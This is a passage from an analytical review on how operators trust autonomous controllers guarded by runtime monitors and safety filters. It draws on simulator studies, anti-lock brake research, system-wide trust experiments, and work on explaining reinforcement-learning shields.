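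It is unclear how often the filter failed. Agbeyibor and colleagues write of "a few instances", but they also describe five outlying damage scores caused by filter failures and five more extreme scores that they left off the same plot. Each participant flew the high-workload Collision Avoidance mission only once, so ten such scores would be more than a third of those missions. The paper gives no cause for the five omitted scores. If they were also filter failures, the claim that collision avoidance effectively assured safety is too strong.

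The researchers regard the damage as an example of overreliance, which is a reasonable interpretation, but there are others. A participant who was busy classifying 20 ships may have had no time to check the aircraft's path, even if they had little trust in it. Another may have noticed the danger and rerouted the aircraft, but it turned too slowly. A third may have been watching and expected the filter to act at the last moment, since an aircraft whose filter has failed looks much like one whose filter is about to act until it is too late to intervene.

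Separating these explanations would require knowing when each failure began, where the participant was looking, and when they first tried to change course. The researchers tracked participants' eyes and interface actions, so this analysis may be possible. Without it, the damage shows that people did not rescue the aircraft in time, but not whether they trusted it too much.

### What the comparison can show

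Unlike Waypoint mode, Collision Avoidance mode had a safety filter and a path planner, which used the A* search algorithm to find routes around the ships. The planner may have prevented much of the damage before the filter had anything to correct, and its detours may have lengthened the missions. To isolate the filter's effect, researchers would have to run the planner in both modes and the filter in only one.

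The most worrying result concerns situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next. At high workload, 70.3% of participants correctly answered a question about the situation after flying in Waypoint mode, but only 44.4% did after Collision Avoidance mode. Agbeyibor and colleagues conclude that awareness fell and suggest overreliance or excessive workload as the reason.

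But participants answered different questions in the two modes. In the paper's example for Waypoint mode, they had to say how many red targets had appeared. In its example for Collision Avoidance mode, they had to say which quadrant of the search area had the fewest ships. The second question may have been harder. The first also suited Waypoint mode, in which participants had to track armed ships to steer around them. People can remember what they needed for their task and forget the rest without having a worse overall grasp of the situation.

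The samples are also small. The percentages correspond to 19 and 12 correct answers out of 27, and the paper reports no significance test for the difference. Because the same people answered both questions, the appropriate test is a paired one, and its result depends on how many people got only one question right. If everyone who answered correctly after Collision Avoidance also answered correctly after Waypoint, an exact paired test gives $p \approx 0.016$. With the least possible overlap, it gives $p \approx 0.21$. The statistical evidence could therefore be fairly strong or quite weak, and even strong evidence would not remove the problem with the questions.

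According to the companion presentation, participants' awareness at high workload was highest in a different mode, in which the automated pilot suggested search patterns and participants had to accept or reject them. This fits the idea that making decisions keeps people informed, but the comparison would need to use the same questions in every mode to be convincing.

The trust questionnaire doesn't help here because participants answered it only once, after flying with all four automated pilots, including one that could refuse their waypoints. In the interviews, participants who had experienced a filter failure said that their trust fell afterwards. Agbeyibor and colleagues describe this as calibrating trust more appropriately. They may be right, but a fall in trust is an improvement only if trust was too high before and does not drop too far. Judging that would require trust ratings from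 before and after the failure and an estimate of how often the filter failed.

The study therefore demonstrates a hazard better than it measures overtrust. It shows that a filter can reduce damage in most missions but fail without warning in a few, leaving an unprepared person as the only remaining safeguard.

### Risk compensation with anti-lock brakes

The best evidence on risk compensation comes from anti-lock brakes, which stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so that the driver can still steer. Like a safety filter, they modify the driver's pedal command when necessary. They performed very well on test tracks.

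Researchers in Munich used anti-lock brakes to test risk homeostasis theory, which holds that people adjust their behaviour to keep risk at a level they are willing to accept. According to the theory, the brakes should not reduce accidents in the long run, because drivers will offset the extra safety by driving less cautiously. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes how the researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with and without the brakes. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

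Random assignment is this study's main strength. Cautious people may be more likely to buy a car with extra safety equipment, so a difference between owners with and without it could come from their caution rather than the equipment.

Evans, a researcher at General Motors, recounts in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the two groups of taxis had similar overall crash rates but different types of crashes. Evans adds that the crashes apparently caused by the brakes were less severe than those they prevented. This suggests that the brakes reduced harm overall, though people often conclude from the similar crash rates that drivers cancelled out the benefit.

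The Munich researchers identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including driving inattentively when they felt safer and overestimating their safety under certain conditions. The first is closer to complacency and the second to misunderstanding what the system covers, so the crash figures do not measure only boldness.

A later study, *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), filmed 213 taxis on their way to Oslo airport and matched the recordings to questionnaires that the drivers filled in on arrival. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front significantly more closely but did not go faster, possibly because the traffic was too dense. Their drivers also wore seat belts less often, but differences between the drivers or the cars might explain that.

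The Oslo researchers had expected drivers to compensate more for equipment that prevents accidents than for equipment that only reduces injuries, such as airbags, and the taxis' following distances supported this. A runtime monitor is also meant to prevent accidents, so the finding is relevant to it. But the researchers did not assign the taxis at random, so the result is weaker evidence of cause than the Munich comparison.

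American studies on ordinary roads found less of an effect. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002) lent instrumented cars to 12 commuters for two months. Each commuter drove with working anti-lock brakes for one month. For the other, the researchers removed the system's fuse and hid every sign of the system on the car. Anti-lock brakes had no significant effect on speed, acceleration, following distance, lane changes or steering. The method was sensitive enough to detect the expected differences between younger and older drivers, but 12 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

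Mazzae and colleagues also describe a roadside study in Ohio, in which researchers measured the speed of passing cars and used licence plates to identify those with anti-lock brakes. Cars with the brakes were slightly faster at each site, but the difference was not statistically significant.

By contrast, an earlier experiment by Smiley and Rochford found clear compensation on a closed course. Of 80 participants, 40 drove with anti-lock brakes after being told their benefits, and half of those also practised emergency braking. The drivers who had practised went faster than those with standard brakes. Ordinary drivers seldom get such preparation, which may be why the effect was much harder to find on the road. Operators of runtime monitors often will get it, because good training explains the monitor and lets them see it work.

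### Other reasons for disappointing results

Safety equipment can do less good than engineers expect even if its users take no more risks than before. Science Serving Society, a website that carries Evans's work, explains how to distinguish between the change in safety that engineering alone should bring and the way users react. If $E$ is the reduction in harm that engineers expect when behaviour stays the same, and $A$ is the actual reduction, the share of the expected benefit that is lost is $1 - A/E$. If engineers expect a 15% reduction and the actual reduction is 10%, a third of the benefit is lost. Some of that loss may have causes other than risk compensation.

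One cause is that people may not use the equipment properly. In a British accident study, TRL, a transport research organisation, found that anti-lock brakes were associated with more accidents among older men and among women. It suggested that something about the system kept many drivers from benefiting, even when they knew about the system. Mazzae and colleagues describe a test-track experiment that supports this, in which 69% of drivers did not press the pedal hard enough to activate anti-lock brakes or lock the wheels when a foam car suddenly appeared in front of them on a dry surface.

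The equipment can also cause new crashes without making anyone drive more boldly. Evans used crash data from five American states to compare the 1991 versions of seven vehicle models, which lacked anti-lock brakes, with the 1992 versions, which had them. On wet roads, the brakes reduced the risk of hitting the vehicle in front by about 32% but increased the risk of being hit from behind by about 30%. A driver who stops in a shorter distance gives the driver behind less room to stop.

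Mistaken beliefs are another cause. In an American telephone survey that Mazzae and colleagues summarise, many drivers did not know what anti-lock brakes did, and 18% did not know whether their own car had them. Some owners were overconfident, thinking, for example, that the brakes let them follow other vehicles more closely. Others misinterpreted the feel of the pedal when the system activated, which could lead them to release the brake when they most needed it.

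Drivers also might not expect anti-lock brakes to lengthen some stops. In tests of nine vehicles, the brakes shortened most stops but lengthened those on loose gravel by 27% on average. Even an attentive, cautious driver may leave too little room on gravel if they believe that anti-lock brakes always shorten stops.

Mazzae and colleagues point out that the survey is also a problem for risk compensation, since drivers cannot easily adapt to something they know little about. Compensation is most plausible when people know they have protection and can feel it working, as with F-16 pilots who have Auto GCAS or anyone whose display shows when a filter is active. One F-16 pilot admitted to being more comfortable flying lower with the system. Compensation is less plausible for a passenger who has never heard of the monitor.

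Automatic emergency braking is closer to a runtime monitor than anti-lock brakes are, because it can act before the driver does anything. UDV, a German insurers' research organisation, cites American insurance studies from 2020, 2021 and 2025 that found considerably fewer claims for cars with the system. These comparisons may not account for every difference between drivers. Still, if drivers compensated, they evidently did not cancel the whole benefit.

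### When added reliance becomes overtrust

Defenders of monitors can accept much of this evidence and still deny that it shows a problem, because people should rely more on a safer system. An operator who watches a well-protected aircraft as closely as an unprotected one wastes attention that other work needs, and may be less safe overall.

A simple model shows when watching less is reasonable. Let $p$ be the probability that, in a given minute, the aircraft heads into a danger that the monitor will not stop. Let $q$ be the probability that a check by the operator would prevent the harm, $H$ the size of that harm, and $c$ the cost of checking, in work left undone. A check is worth making when

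$$p\,q\,H > c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{c}{qH}.$$

With the invented values $c = 1$, $q = 0.8$ and $H = 100$, checking is worthwhile when $p$ is above 1 in 80. Without a filter, the aircraft heads into danger in 1 minute out of 10, so the operator should check every minute. With a filter in open water, $p$ is 1 in 200, and the operator can reasonably get on with other work. In crowded water, where the filter sometimes finds no solution, $p$ is 1 in 40, and the operator should start checking again.

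An operator who never checks therefore relies on the filter sensibly in open water and too much in crowded water. Added reliance becomes overtrust when the operator believes the risk is below the threshold but it is actually above it. The threshold also falls as the potential harm grows. If the harm is 100 times greater, the operator should check whenever the risk exceeds 1 in 8,000, so even the small risk in open water justifies constant checking.

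The model also shows why telling operators to be more vigilant may achieve little. If a failed filter looks just like one that is about to act, a check might prevent the harm only 10% of the time. With the original stakes, checking would then be worthwhile only if the risk exceeded 1 in 10, which it would not do even in crowded water. The danger would be as great as before, but the operator could do little about it. An alarm that signals the failure would help far more than an instruction to keep watching.

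Similar reasoning applies to boldness. In the earlier example of partial coverage, the monitor reduced harmful missions from 1.2% to 0.22%, so bolder operators would have to multiply their exposure to both kinds of hazard by about 5.5 to cancel the benefit. The margin is smaller if the covered and uncovered hazards each cause harm in 1% of missions. A monitor that stops 98% of the covered harm then reduces the total from 2% to 1.02%, and operators who double their exposure to both hazards raise it to 2.04%, slightly more than without the monitor.

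Taking some extra risk because a monitor offers protection can be sensible, for instance when a pilot flies lower to stay out of an enemy's sight. But the pilot can judge that risk properly only if they know which of the added dangers the monitor will stop.

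## Whether operators judge the controller and the monitor separately

When the monitor intervenes, it may have stopped a real danger, the controller may be prone to unsafe commands, or the monitor may be oversensitive. More than one of these can be true, and each would justify a different change in trust.

Much of the dispute over monitors depends on whether operators judge the controller and the monitor separately. Supporters expect people to credit the monitor with real rescues. Some critics expect people to blame the monitor, or the whole system, for each interruption, while others expect the monitor's good record to raise trust in the controller as well.

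### What one intervention should change

Suppose a controller is equally likely to be good, giving an unsafe command in 1% of missions, or poor, giving one in 10%. The monitor catches every unsafe command. It is equally likely to be precise, intervening needlessly in 1% of missions without an unsafe command, or oversensitive, doing so in 10%. The monitor's quality is independent of the controller's.

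If the controller gives an unsafe command with probability $u$ and the monitor's false alarm rate is $f$, the chance of an intervention in a mission is $u + (1-u)f$. That is 1.99% for a good controller with a precise monitor and 19% for a poor controller with an oversensitive one. It is 10.9% for both of the mixed combinations. All four combinations were equally likely beforehand, so after one unexplained intervention Bayes' rule gives

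$$P(\text{poor controller}) = \frac{10.9 + 19}{1.99 + 10.9 + 10.9 + 19} \approx 0.70.$$

The same calculation gives 70% for an oversensitive monitor. The table shows how these probabilities change with what the operator learns. The last column gives the chance that the controller's next mission will include an unsafe command, which is the risk the operator would take by switching the monitor off.

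| What the operator learns | Controller is poor | Monitor is oversensitive | Unsafe command next mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% | 5.5% |
| A mission passed without an intervention | 48% | 48% | 5.3% |
| The monitor intervened, cause unknown | 70% | 70% | 7.3% |
| The monitor intervened and was right to | 91% | 50% | 9.2% |
| The monitor intervened needlessly | 48% | 91% | 5.3% |

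An operator who switches the monitor off after a necessary intervention has just been given a new reason to doubt the controller. A needless intervention is a reason to doubt only the monitor, because the controller was behaving safely at the time.

An operator cannot always tell which component is at fault by counting unexplained interventions. A good controller with an oversensitive monitor can produce interventions as often as a poor controller with a precise monitor, so even a thousand missions might not distinguish them. The operator has to find out whether the interventions were needed.

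An unexplained intervention also makes the two judgements depend on each other. If an engineer later confirms that the monitor is precise, the probability that the controller is poor rises from 70% to 85%. If the monitor proves to be oversensitive, that probability falls to 64%. News about one component should therefore affect trust in the other, so an operator whose trust in both changes together is not necessarily making a mistake.

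In practice, a rescue should improve the operator's opinion of the monitor, but the example rules this out by assuming that the monitor never misses. If an operator initially thinks the monitor is equally likely to catch all unsafe commands or only half of them, then after one confirmed rescue the operator should consider the first possibility twice as likely as the second.

### How distrust spreads between aids

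Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which several automated aids work side by side and one of them makes errors. A person with component-specific trust judges each aid by its own record. With system-wide trust, one aid's errors also change the person's trust in the others.

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 participants watch two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying an uncrewed aircraft. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate of reliability. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes Keller and Rice's journal article on the same question. In that study, aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, and participants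 could agree with an aid or ignore it. An unreliable aid reduced trust in a reliable one. But the sample was small and came from one university, and with only two gauges, one unreliable aid made up half the system.

Later experiments made the unreliable aid a smaller part of the system. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four gauges with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Participants performed better when they received information and feedback about the aids, but how often they agreed with each aid still indicated largely system-wide trust.

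Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark then used eight gauges, each with its own aid, in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013). Seven aids were perfect, and the eighth was either perfect or 70% reliable. When it was unreliable, its errors were either all false alarms or all misses. Distrust still spread from the faulty aid to the perfect ones, more so with false alarms than with misses. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, report the same pattern with the same design, both in how participants responded to alarms and in how much they relied on the aids when no alarm sounded.

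If this carries over to runtime monitors, an oversensitive monitor could make operators distrust a good controller. That would support the view that interventions reduce trust.

Combining the aids into one estimate would also lead participants to trust the faulty aid too much. If they averaged the eight aids' reliability, they would judge every aid to be about 96% reliable, underrating each perfect aid by 4 percentage points and overrating the faulty one by 26. In practice, according to Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, participants in such studies typically lose the most trust in the faulty component and a smaller amount in the reliable ones.

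Rice and his collaborators produced much of this evidence, but other groups have found the effect too. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, examined it in people supervising several uncrewed aircraft. According to Lopez and colleagues, feedback on each aircraft's performance stopped participants from trusting them all equally, but one unreliable aircraft still reduced trust in the rest. Lopez and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kluck and colleagues (2018) in which loss of trust still spread among four aircraft that differed in colour, size and wing shape.

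Rice and colleagues also found that one device's failure could lower trust in quite different devices. They asked 94 Americans in an online survey to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot announced that the automation had failed. Respondents rated their trust in the masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video monitor from −3 to +3. Those who had read about the failure gave lower ratings overall, not just for the masks. A second survey of 120 people described a rental car whose low-fuel light came on with a nearly full tank, and found that the loss of trust similarly spread to devices such as the cruise control and anti-lock brakes.

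The difference between the two versions of the story accounted for 37% of the relevant variation in trust in the first survey and 33% in the second (partial eta squared). These figures overstate how much distrust spread to other devices, because they include lost trust in the device that failed. Respondents also did not know whether the devices shared a cause of failure. A faulty fuel light could mean that the rental company neglects maintenance, and then it would be sensible to trust the brakes less.

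### When people keep components apart

The earliest studies in this line of research found that trust can be specific to one component of a system. In experiments that Lee and Moray published in 1992 and 1994, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which they could control by hand or leave to automation. One subsystem sometimes failed to carry out an action. According to Lopez and colleagues' summary of the results, trust in that subsystem could change without affecting trust in the others.

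Lopez and colleagues suggest that people judge components separately more easily when they are free to decide how to use them. Studies that find system-wide trust often impose time pressure, a difficult task or a second task. This could explain why the plant operators and the gauge watchers behaved differently, but the difference might instead be due to longer exposure, because the plant experiments ran over several days.

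In one experiment, 82 students adjusted the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the others had a different voice for each room. Every assistant worked perfectly for 12 trials. For the next 48, the living-room lighting worked only 60% of the time, and the assistant announced each failure. Students rated their trust in the automation for each room from 0 to 100 after each phase.

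With four voices, trust in the living-room automation fell from 45 to 24, while trust in the other rooms stayed between about 42 and 45. With one voice, it fell from 47 to 21, but trust in the other rooms rose from about 46 to between 63 and 68. Lopez and colleagues conclude that separate voices promoted trust specific to each component, since trust in the reliable rooms changed only when all the rooms shared one voice.

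The students with one voice may still have been better calibrated. The other three rooms never failed, so a rating of 65 seems more accurate than 42. Lopez and colleagues consider this explanation but prefer their own, because students' opinions of those rooms changed although the rooms' reliability did not. Trust can be component-specific without being calibrated, because someone can judge every component separately and still be wrong about all of them.

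The number of voices had no significant effect on which automation the students used. Both groups could do the whole job by hand, without time pressure or any penalty for failure, so they were hardly vulnerable to the automation's mistakes. This limits what we can infer from their ratings about trust when people could get hurt.

Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, describes a more realistic test, in which Joseph Lyons and colleagues put 13 experienced fighter pilots in an immersive cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six scenarios with four uncrewed aircraft and then chose one of the four to strike a ground target. In four of the scenarios, one aircraft made errors. Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, describe what appears to be the same study while data were still being collected. The faulty aircraft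 fell behind in formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot didn't report this within 20 seconds, a battle manager pointed it out over the headset.

The pilots' trust in the reliable aircraft did not fall significantly. Giving the aircraft different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities had no significant effect. Lyons told Dolan that the sample was "pretty small" and that other researchers need to replicate the result. With 13 people, a simple paired comparison would reliably detect only a fall of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, although repeated scenarios may have made the study more sensitive. The pilots may be better than students at judging machines separately, or the effect may have been too small to detect. The pilots also always knew which aircraft had made the error.

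In *Moderators of Trust and Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008), participants used two aids in a simulated search of an office building. They could tell a reliable aid from an unreliable one, but each aid still biased their trust in the other. The size and direction of the bias depended on whether participants believed the aids were two humans, two similar robots or two different robots. A reliable aid can therefore look better next to an unreliable one. Similarly, an unreliable controller could make its runtime monitor seem more dependable than it is.

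### How far the gauge experiments apply to a monitor

The gauge experiments are a fair model of whether seeing one component fail makes a person trust another less, but they poorly represent how an operator works out which component failed. Each gauge had its own aid, so the source of an error was obvious. When a monitor intervenes, both the monitor and the controller are involved, and the operator may have no way to tell which was at fault.

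How often an operator sees the monitor act also depends on the controller. A very good controller issues few unsafe commands, so the operator rarely sees the monitor stop one and has little chance to learn how well it works. In the gauge experiments, by contrast, one aid's errors did not change what another aid had to do. The controller and monitor may also share a navigation unit or a camera, and if that part fails, distrust should spread to both.

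Operators may not know that there are two components to judge. Lopez and colleagues argue that people divide a system into parts by what its interface shows them, not by its software. A driver may regard adaptive cruise control as one thing, however many algorithms it contains. If a safety filter only makes an autonomous car slow down slightly earlier, passengers may credit the controller for the smooth driving. The monitor could then inflate trust in a poor controller without any trust spreading between components, because the passengers don't know that the monitor exists.

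Separate judgements also matter less when people cannot act on them. A participant can ignore one gauge's aid and follow another's, but a passenger has to accept or reject the controller and monitor together. That choice depends on how safe the protected system is, so a single overall judgement may be enough. A supervisor who can take over from the controller while leaving the monitor on has much more use for separate judgements. Lopez and colleagues similarly note that when a processing plant is safe only if every subsystem works, it may be right to stop using all of them when one becomes unreliable.

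The studies of real monitors do not show whether operators judge an autonomous controller and its monitor separately. The F-16 pilots and the racing drivers were controlling the vehicles, so they could easily tell the monitor's actions from their own. Participants in the maritime simulator did not rate the safety filter separately.

### An experiment to test the transfer

A direct test would give supervisors an autonomous controller with a monitor and vary the quality of each. Researchers could set the rates of unsafe commands and false alarms at either 5% or 30%, because rates of 1% and 10% would require too many missions for a laboratory session. Over 60 missions, a good controller with an oversensitive monitor would produce about 20 interventions, of which 3 were needed, while a poor controller with a precise monitor would produce about 20, of which 18 were needed.

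The researchers would tell half of the participants in each group whether each intervention had been needed. Everyone would then estimate how many unsafe commands the controller would give in the next 100 missions, and how many times the monitor would intervene needlessly. Participants who judge the components separately should blame the monitor in one group and the controller in the other. If they form a single overall impression, their estimates should differ much less between the groups. Participants who are not told should give similar estimates in both groups, unless they can see for themselves which commands were dangerous.

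Researchers could test whether the gauge results transfer to monitors by giving a further set of participants the same sequence of good and bad events from two separate aids, with neither able to override the other. If distrust spread equally in both arrangements, researchers could apply the gauge results to monitors with more confidence. If it spread more in the monitored system, some of that spread would be reasonable whenever the cause of an intervention was unclear, so the comparison should focus on participants who knew the cause. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups would take about 64 people in each, far more than the 13 pilots in the simulator.

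The experiment should also let participants act on their judgements by taking over from the controller, adjusting the monitor or switching it off. If people who know that 18 of 20 interventions were needed still switch the monitor off, they are blaming it for the controller's failures. If they leave it on but stop checking the controller, they may be crediting the controller with safety that the monitor provides, or may reasonably have decided that the monitor makes checking unnecessary. Their estimates of how often the controller issues unsafe commands would help to distinguish these explanations.

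## Whether displays and explanations improve calibration

Operators need to know whether an intervention was needed to tell which component was at fault, and a display could show them. In the earlier worked example, learning this moved the probability of a poor controller from 70% up to 91% or down to 48%.

A display could also reassure people about a machine without telling them anything useful. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, defines an "assurance" as any property or behaviour of an intelligent machine that raises or lowers a user's trust. A good display should lower trust when a monitor's sensor has failed.

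### What an interface can show

An interface for a protected system can show at least five kinds of information, and each could correct a different error.

| What the display shows | Error it could correct | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the safety limit | Judging a well-timed intervention premature | The operator uses the display as a gauge for working closer to the limit |
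| That the monitor has intervened | Crediting the controller with the monitor's work | The operator still doesn't know whether the intervention was needed |
| The reason for the intervention | Blaming the wrong component | A plausible reason makes a needless intervention look justified |
| Whether the monitor is working | Relying on a monitor that has failed | The display shows a failed monitor as working |
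| Which hazards the monitor covers | Expecting protection from other hazards | The list omits hazards that the designers did not think of |

The Auto GCAS chevrons, a distance display, had both of the effects in the first row. In the racing study by Oh and colleagues, drivers were shown interventions through arrows that appeared whenever a filter changed their commands. Both filter groups had the arrows, so we can't tell from the study what the arrows contributed.

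An article from the U.S. Naval Institute argues that aviators trust an aircraft because they can see the state of its systems and run preflight checks and built-in tests. The article is an opinion piece, not an experiment, but a built-in test would suit a runtime monitor because the monitor may do nothing visible for months.

To see how much such a test could help, suppose a monitor is out of action for 1% of operating time, and a self-test detects 90% of that time and never raises a false warning. When the display shows that the monitor is working, the chance that it has in fact failed is

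$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.1}{0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.1} \approx 0.001,$$

or about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100. The operator can reasonably check the machine less often. But the failures that remain are exactly those the self-test can't detect, and an operator who has learned to rely on the display will be less prepared for them. The silent filter failures in the maritime simulator would have been easy to display.

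A coverage display can easily list limits that software can detect, such as an aircraft flying too slowly for the recovery manoeuvre or a constraint that the operator has switched off for the mission. It can't list a hazard that nobody included in the software's model, so an empty list does not mean that the monitor covers everything.

### Explaining a shield with decision trees

The reason for an intervention is harder to show. In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, a shield is often a huge table listing the permitted actions in every possible situation. The table shows whether the software may accelerate, for example, but not why.

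Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn such a table into a hierarchy of small decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions. They start from a model of how actions change the situation. The risk of a state $s$ over $h$ steps is the lowest probability of a safety violation that any way of acting could achieve. The risk of taking action $a$ in that state is then

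$$\text{risk}_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\text{risk}_{h-1}(s'),$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. In other words, the formula assumes that the software takes one particular action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. An action is acceptable if its risk does not exceed a threshold that the user chooses. This gives four classes of state.

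| Class | Meaning | What the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action is acceptable | Every action |
| Critical | Some actions are acceptable and others are not | Only the acceptable actions |
| Dangerous | No violation has occurred, but no action is acceptable | Only the least risky action |
| Unsafe | A violation has occurred | No action |

The top tree shows why a state belongs to its class. In an example from Rieder and colleagues, a car is 4 metres from an obstacle and its operator asks why it may not keep its speed. The top tree classes the state as critical because the gap is between 3 and 10 metres. A second tree shows that only braking is acceptable because the gap is less than 5 metres. If the operator then asks what is wrong with keeping the speed, the software builds a third tree, which shows possible consequences. The gap would shrink to 2 metres, after which even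 braking would end in a collision within two steps.

The third tree could be particularly useful for explaining interventions that look unnecessary. In one test environment, software crosses a frozen lake where each move has a 5% chance of slipping in the wrong direction, and the risk threshold is 7.5%. The shield blocks a move north from one square because the paths in the tree lead to a hole with a combined probability of 8%. If that is close to the full risk, the move would end harmlessly more than nine times in ten. Someone who judged the shield by the likely outcome would call this a false alarm, but the tree shows that the shield is applying the threshold the user set.

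The trees are much smaller than the tables. For a three-lane motorway on which the car can change speed, the table has 232,216 entries, while the top tree has 57 nodes and the second-level trees average about 45. A single tree for the whole shield has only 555 nodes, so most of the reduction comes from using a tree rather than from splitting it into two levels. With two lanes and a fixed speed, the single tree and the top tree both have seven nodes.

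Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the number of nodes in a tree. They did not test the trees on people, but they mention a user study as future work. A small tree is probably easier to read than a large one, but its size does not show whether an operator will draw the right conclusion from it. The small trees also depend partly on designers supplying meaningful quantities, such as the distance to the nearest hole.

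The word "safe" could mislead people, because the motorway shield considers only collisions. A label such as "no collision risk found" would be less likely to make operators overestimate what the monitor covers. The top tree also reproduces the shield's classification exactly, so it will clearly and accurately explain a wrong decision if the model behind the shield is wrong.

### Understanding an agent and choosing the right one

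Even an explanation that people understand may not improve their decisions. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, tested this with three unshielded software agents that played the video game Pacman. One agent pursued the pills that turn ghosts blue and make them worth many points, one pursued the blue ghosts, and one mainly tried to avoid ghosts.

The explanations were counterfactual, meaning they showed a slightly altered scene in which the agent would have acted differently. For example, if an agent takes a detour but goes straight to a pill when the ghost is removed from the scene, the ghost was probably the reason for the detour. A shield could similarly explain a blocked action by showing how much farther away an obstacle would have to be for the shield to permit the action.

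Huber and colleagues recruited 90 people online and analysed data from 81 of them. A control group of 30 saw five typical scenes for each agent with no explanation. Another 28 also saw counterfactual scenes from an older method, and 23 saw counterfactual scenes from the new method. Participants first identified what mattered most to each agent, scoring up to three points. They then chose which agent should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. Huber and colleagues used these choices as an implicit measure of calibrated trust.

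The new method improved understanding, with an average score of 1.65 points compared with 0.8 in the control group ($p = 0.001$). It did not improve participants' choice of agent. The tests were one-sided, and comparing agent choice between the new method and the control group gave $p = 0.852$, so participants chose slightly worse with the new method.

Huber and colleagues suggest that participants knew what the agents were trying to do but not which strategy worked better. An agent that takes risks to catch blue ghosts can outscore one that survives longer, though people often assume that the longer survivor will score more. Likewise, a supervisor might understand that a monitor brakes at 5 metres without knowing whether that distance is enough.

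The gain in understanding is also less certain than the test suggests. The researchers excluded people who never looked at the counterfactual scenes, a rule that could not apply to the control group. They lost seven of the 30 people assigned to the new method and nobody from the control group, so the remaining users of the new method may have been more diligent than the control group. The explanations were often wrong. When the researchers fed the new method's altered scenes back to the Pacman agents, the agents took the predicted action only 46% to 59% of the time.

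Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, came closer to testing explanations of a runtime monitor. They divided 270 students and online panel members among nine conditions. Participants judged software that steered past obstacles towards a goal while an attacker sometimes forced it to take harmful actions. One of three safety patches protected the software. AdvExRL and RRL-MF each had a separate safety policy for risky situations, much like a shield. SQRL built safety into the main software during training.

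Some participants saw estimates of reward and risk at particular moments. Others saw a map of the software's overall strategy, which grouped similar situations and showed the actions that lead from one group to another. The remaining participants saw a map that included the estimates. At the end, participants had to decide which of two agents was safer. Both were under attack, but only one had a patch. The table shows the share who chose correctly.

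| Safety patch | Estimates only | Map only | Map with estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvExRL | 40% | 83% | 70% |
| RRL-MF | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| SQRL | 77% | 80% | 83% |

AdvExRL withstood the attacks best, but people who saw only the estimates did no better than guessing when comparing it with an unprotected agent. Only 12 of 30 chose correctly with the estimates alone, but 25 of 30 did with the map, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Adding the estimates to the map did not help further. Across the three patches, 84% chose correctly with the map alone and 81% with both.

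These results show that some explanations are better than others at helping people tell a protected agent from an unprotected one, but not that any explanation is better than none, because every group received one. Participants had also watched videos in which the software failed under attack and then succeeded with a patch. Shefin and colleagues think the maps helped by letting people see whether the agent reached its goal, but a supervisor usually has to decide whether to trust a machine before knowing how the mission will end.

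Participants also answered questions about what each agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed. With the combined explanation, they got 77% right for patched agents but only 60% for unprotected ones under attack, so the explanations were less informative in the situation where an operator most needs them.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. For the RRL-MF patch, people who saw only the estimates gave high confidence ratings 72% of the time, compared with 45% for people who saw only the map, although the two groups were almost equally accurate. A researcher who measured only confidence would have concluded that the estimates were a much better explanation than the map.

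The combined explanation was inaccurate. For AdvExRL, it correctly predicted the software's next action 34% of the time and correctly identified whether the ordinary policy or the safety policy was in charge 59% of the time. Operators who used it to tell whether the controller or the monitor had acted would often blame or credit the wrong one. For RRL-MF, it identified the policy in charge correctly 95% of the time, but the ordinary policy chose most of the actions, so always naming that policy would also have scored well.

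### Why ratings can rise without better judgement

People can rate a machine more highly for reasons that have little to do with its performance. Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations*, used a shield to make a robot follow people's preferences as well as avoid unsafe moves. Each of the 26 participants placed obstacles and a goal on a grid and told the robot how they preferred it to travel, such as clockwise around the obstacles. The shield replaced the robot's chosen move with the preferred one if the preferred move was safe and, by the robot's estimate, would work at least as well.

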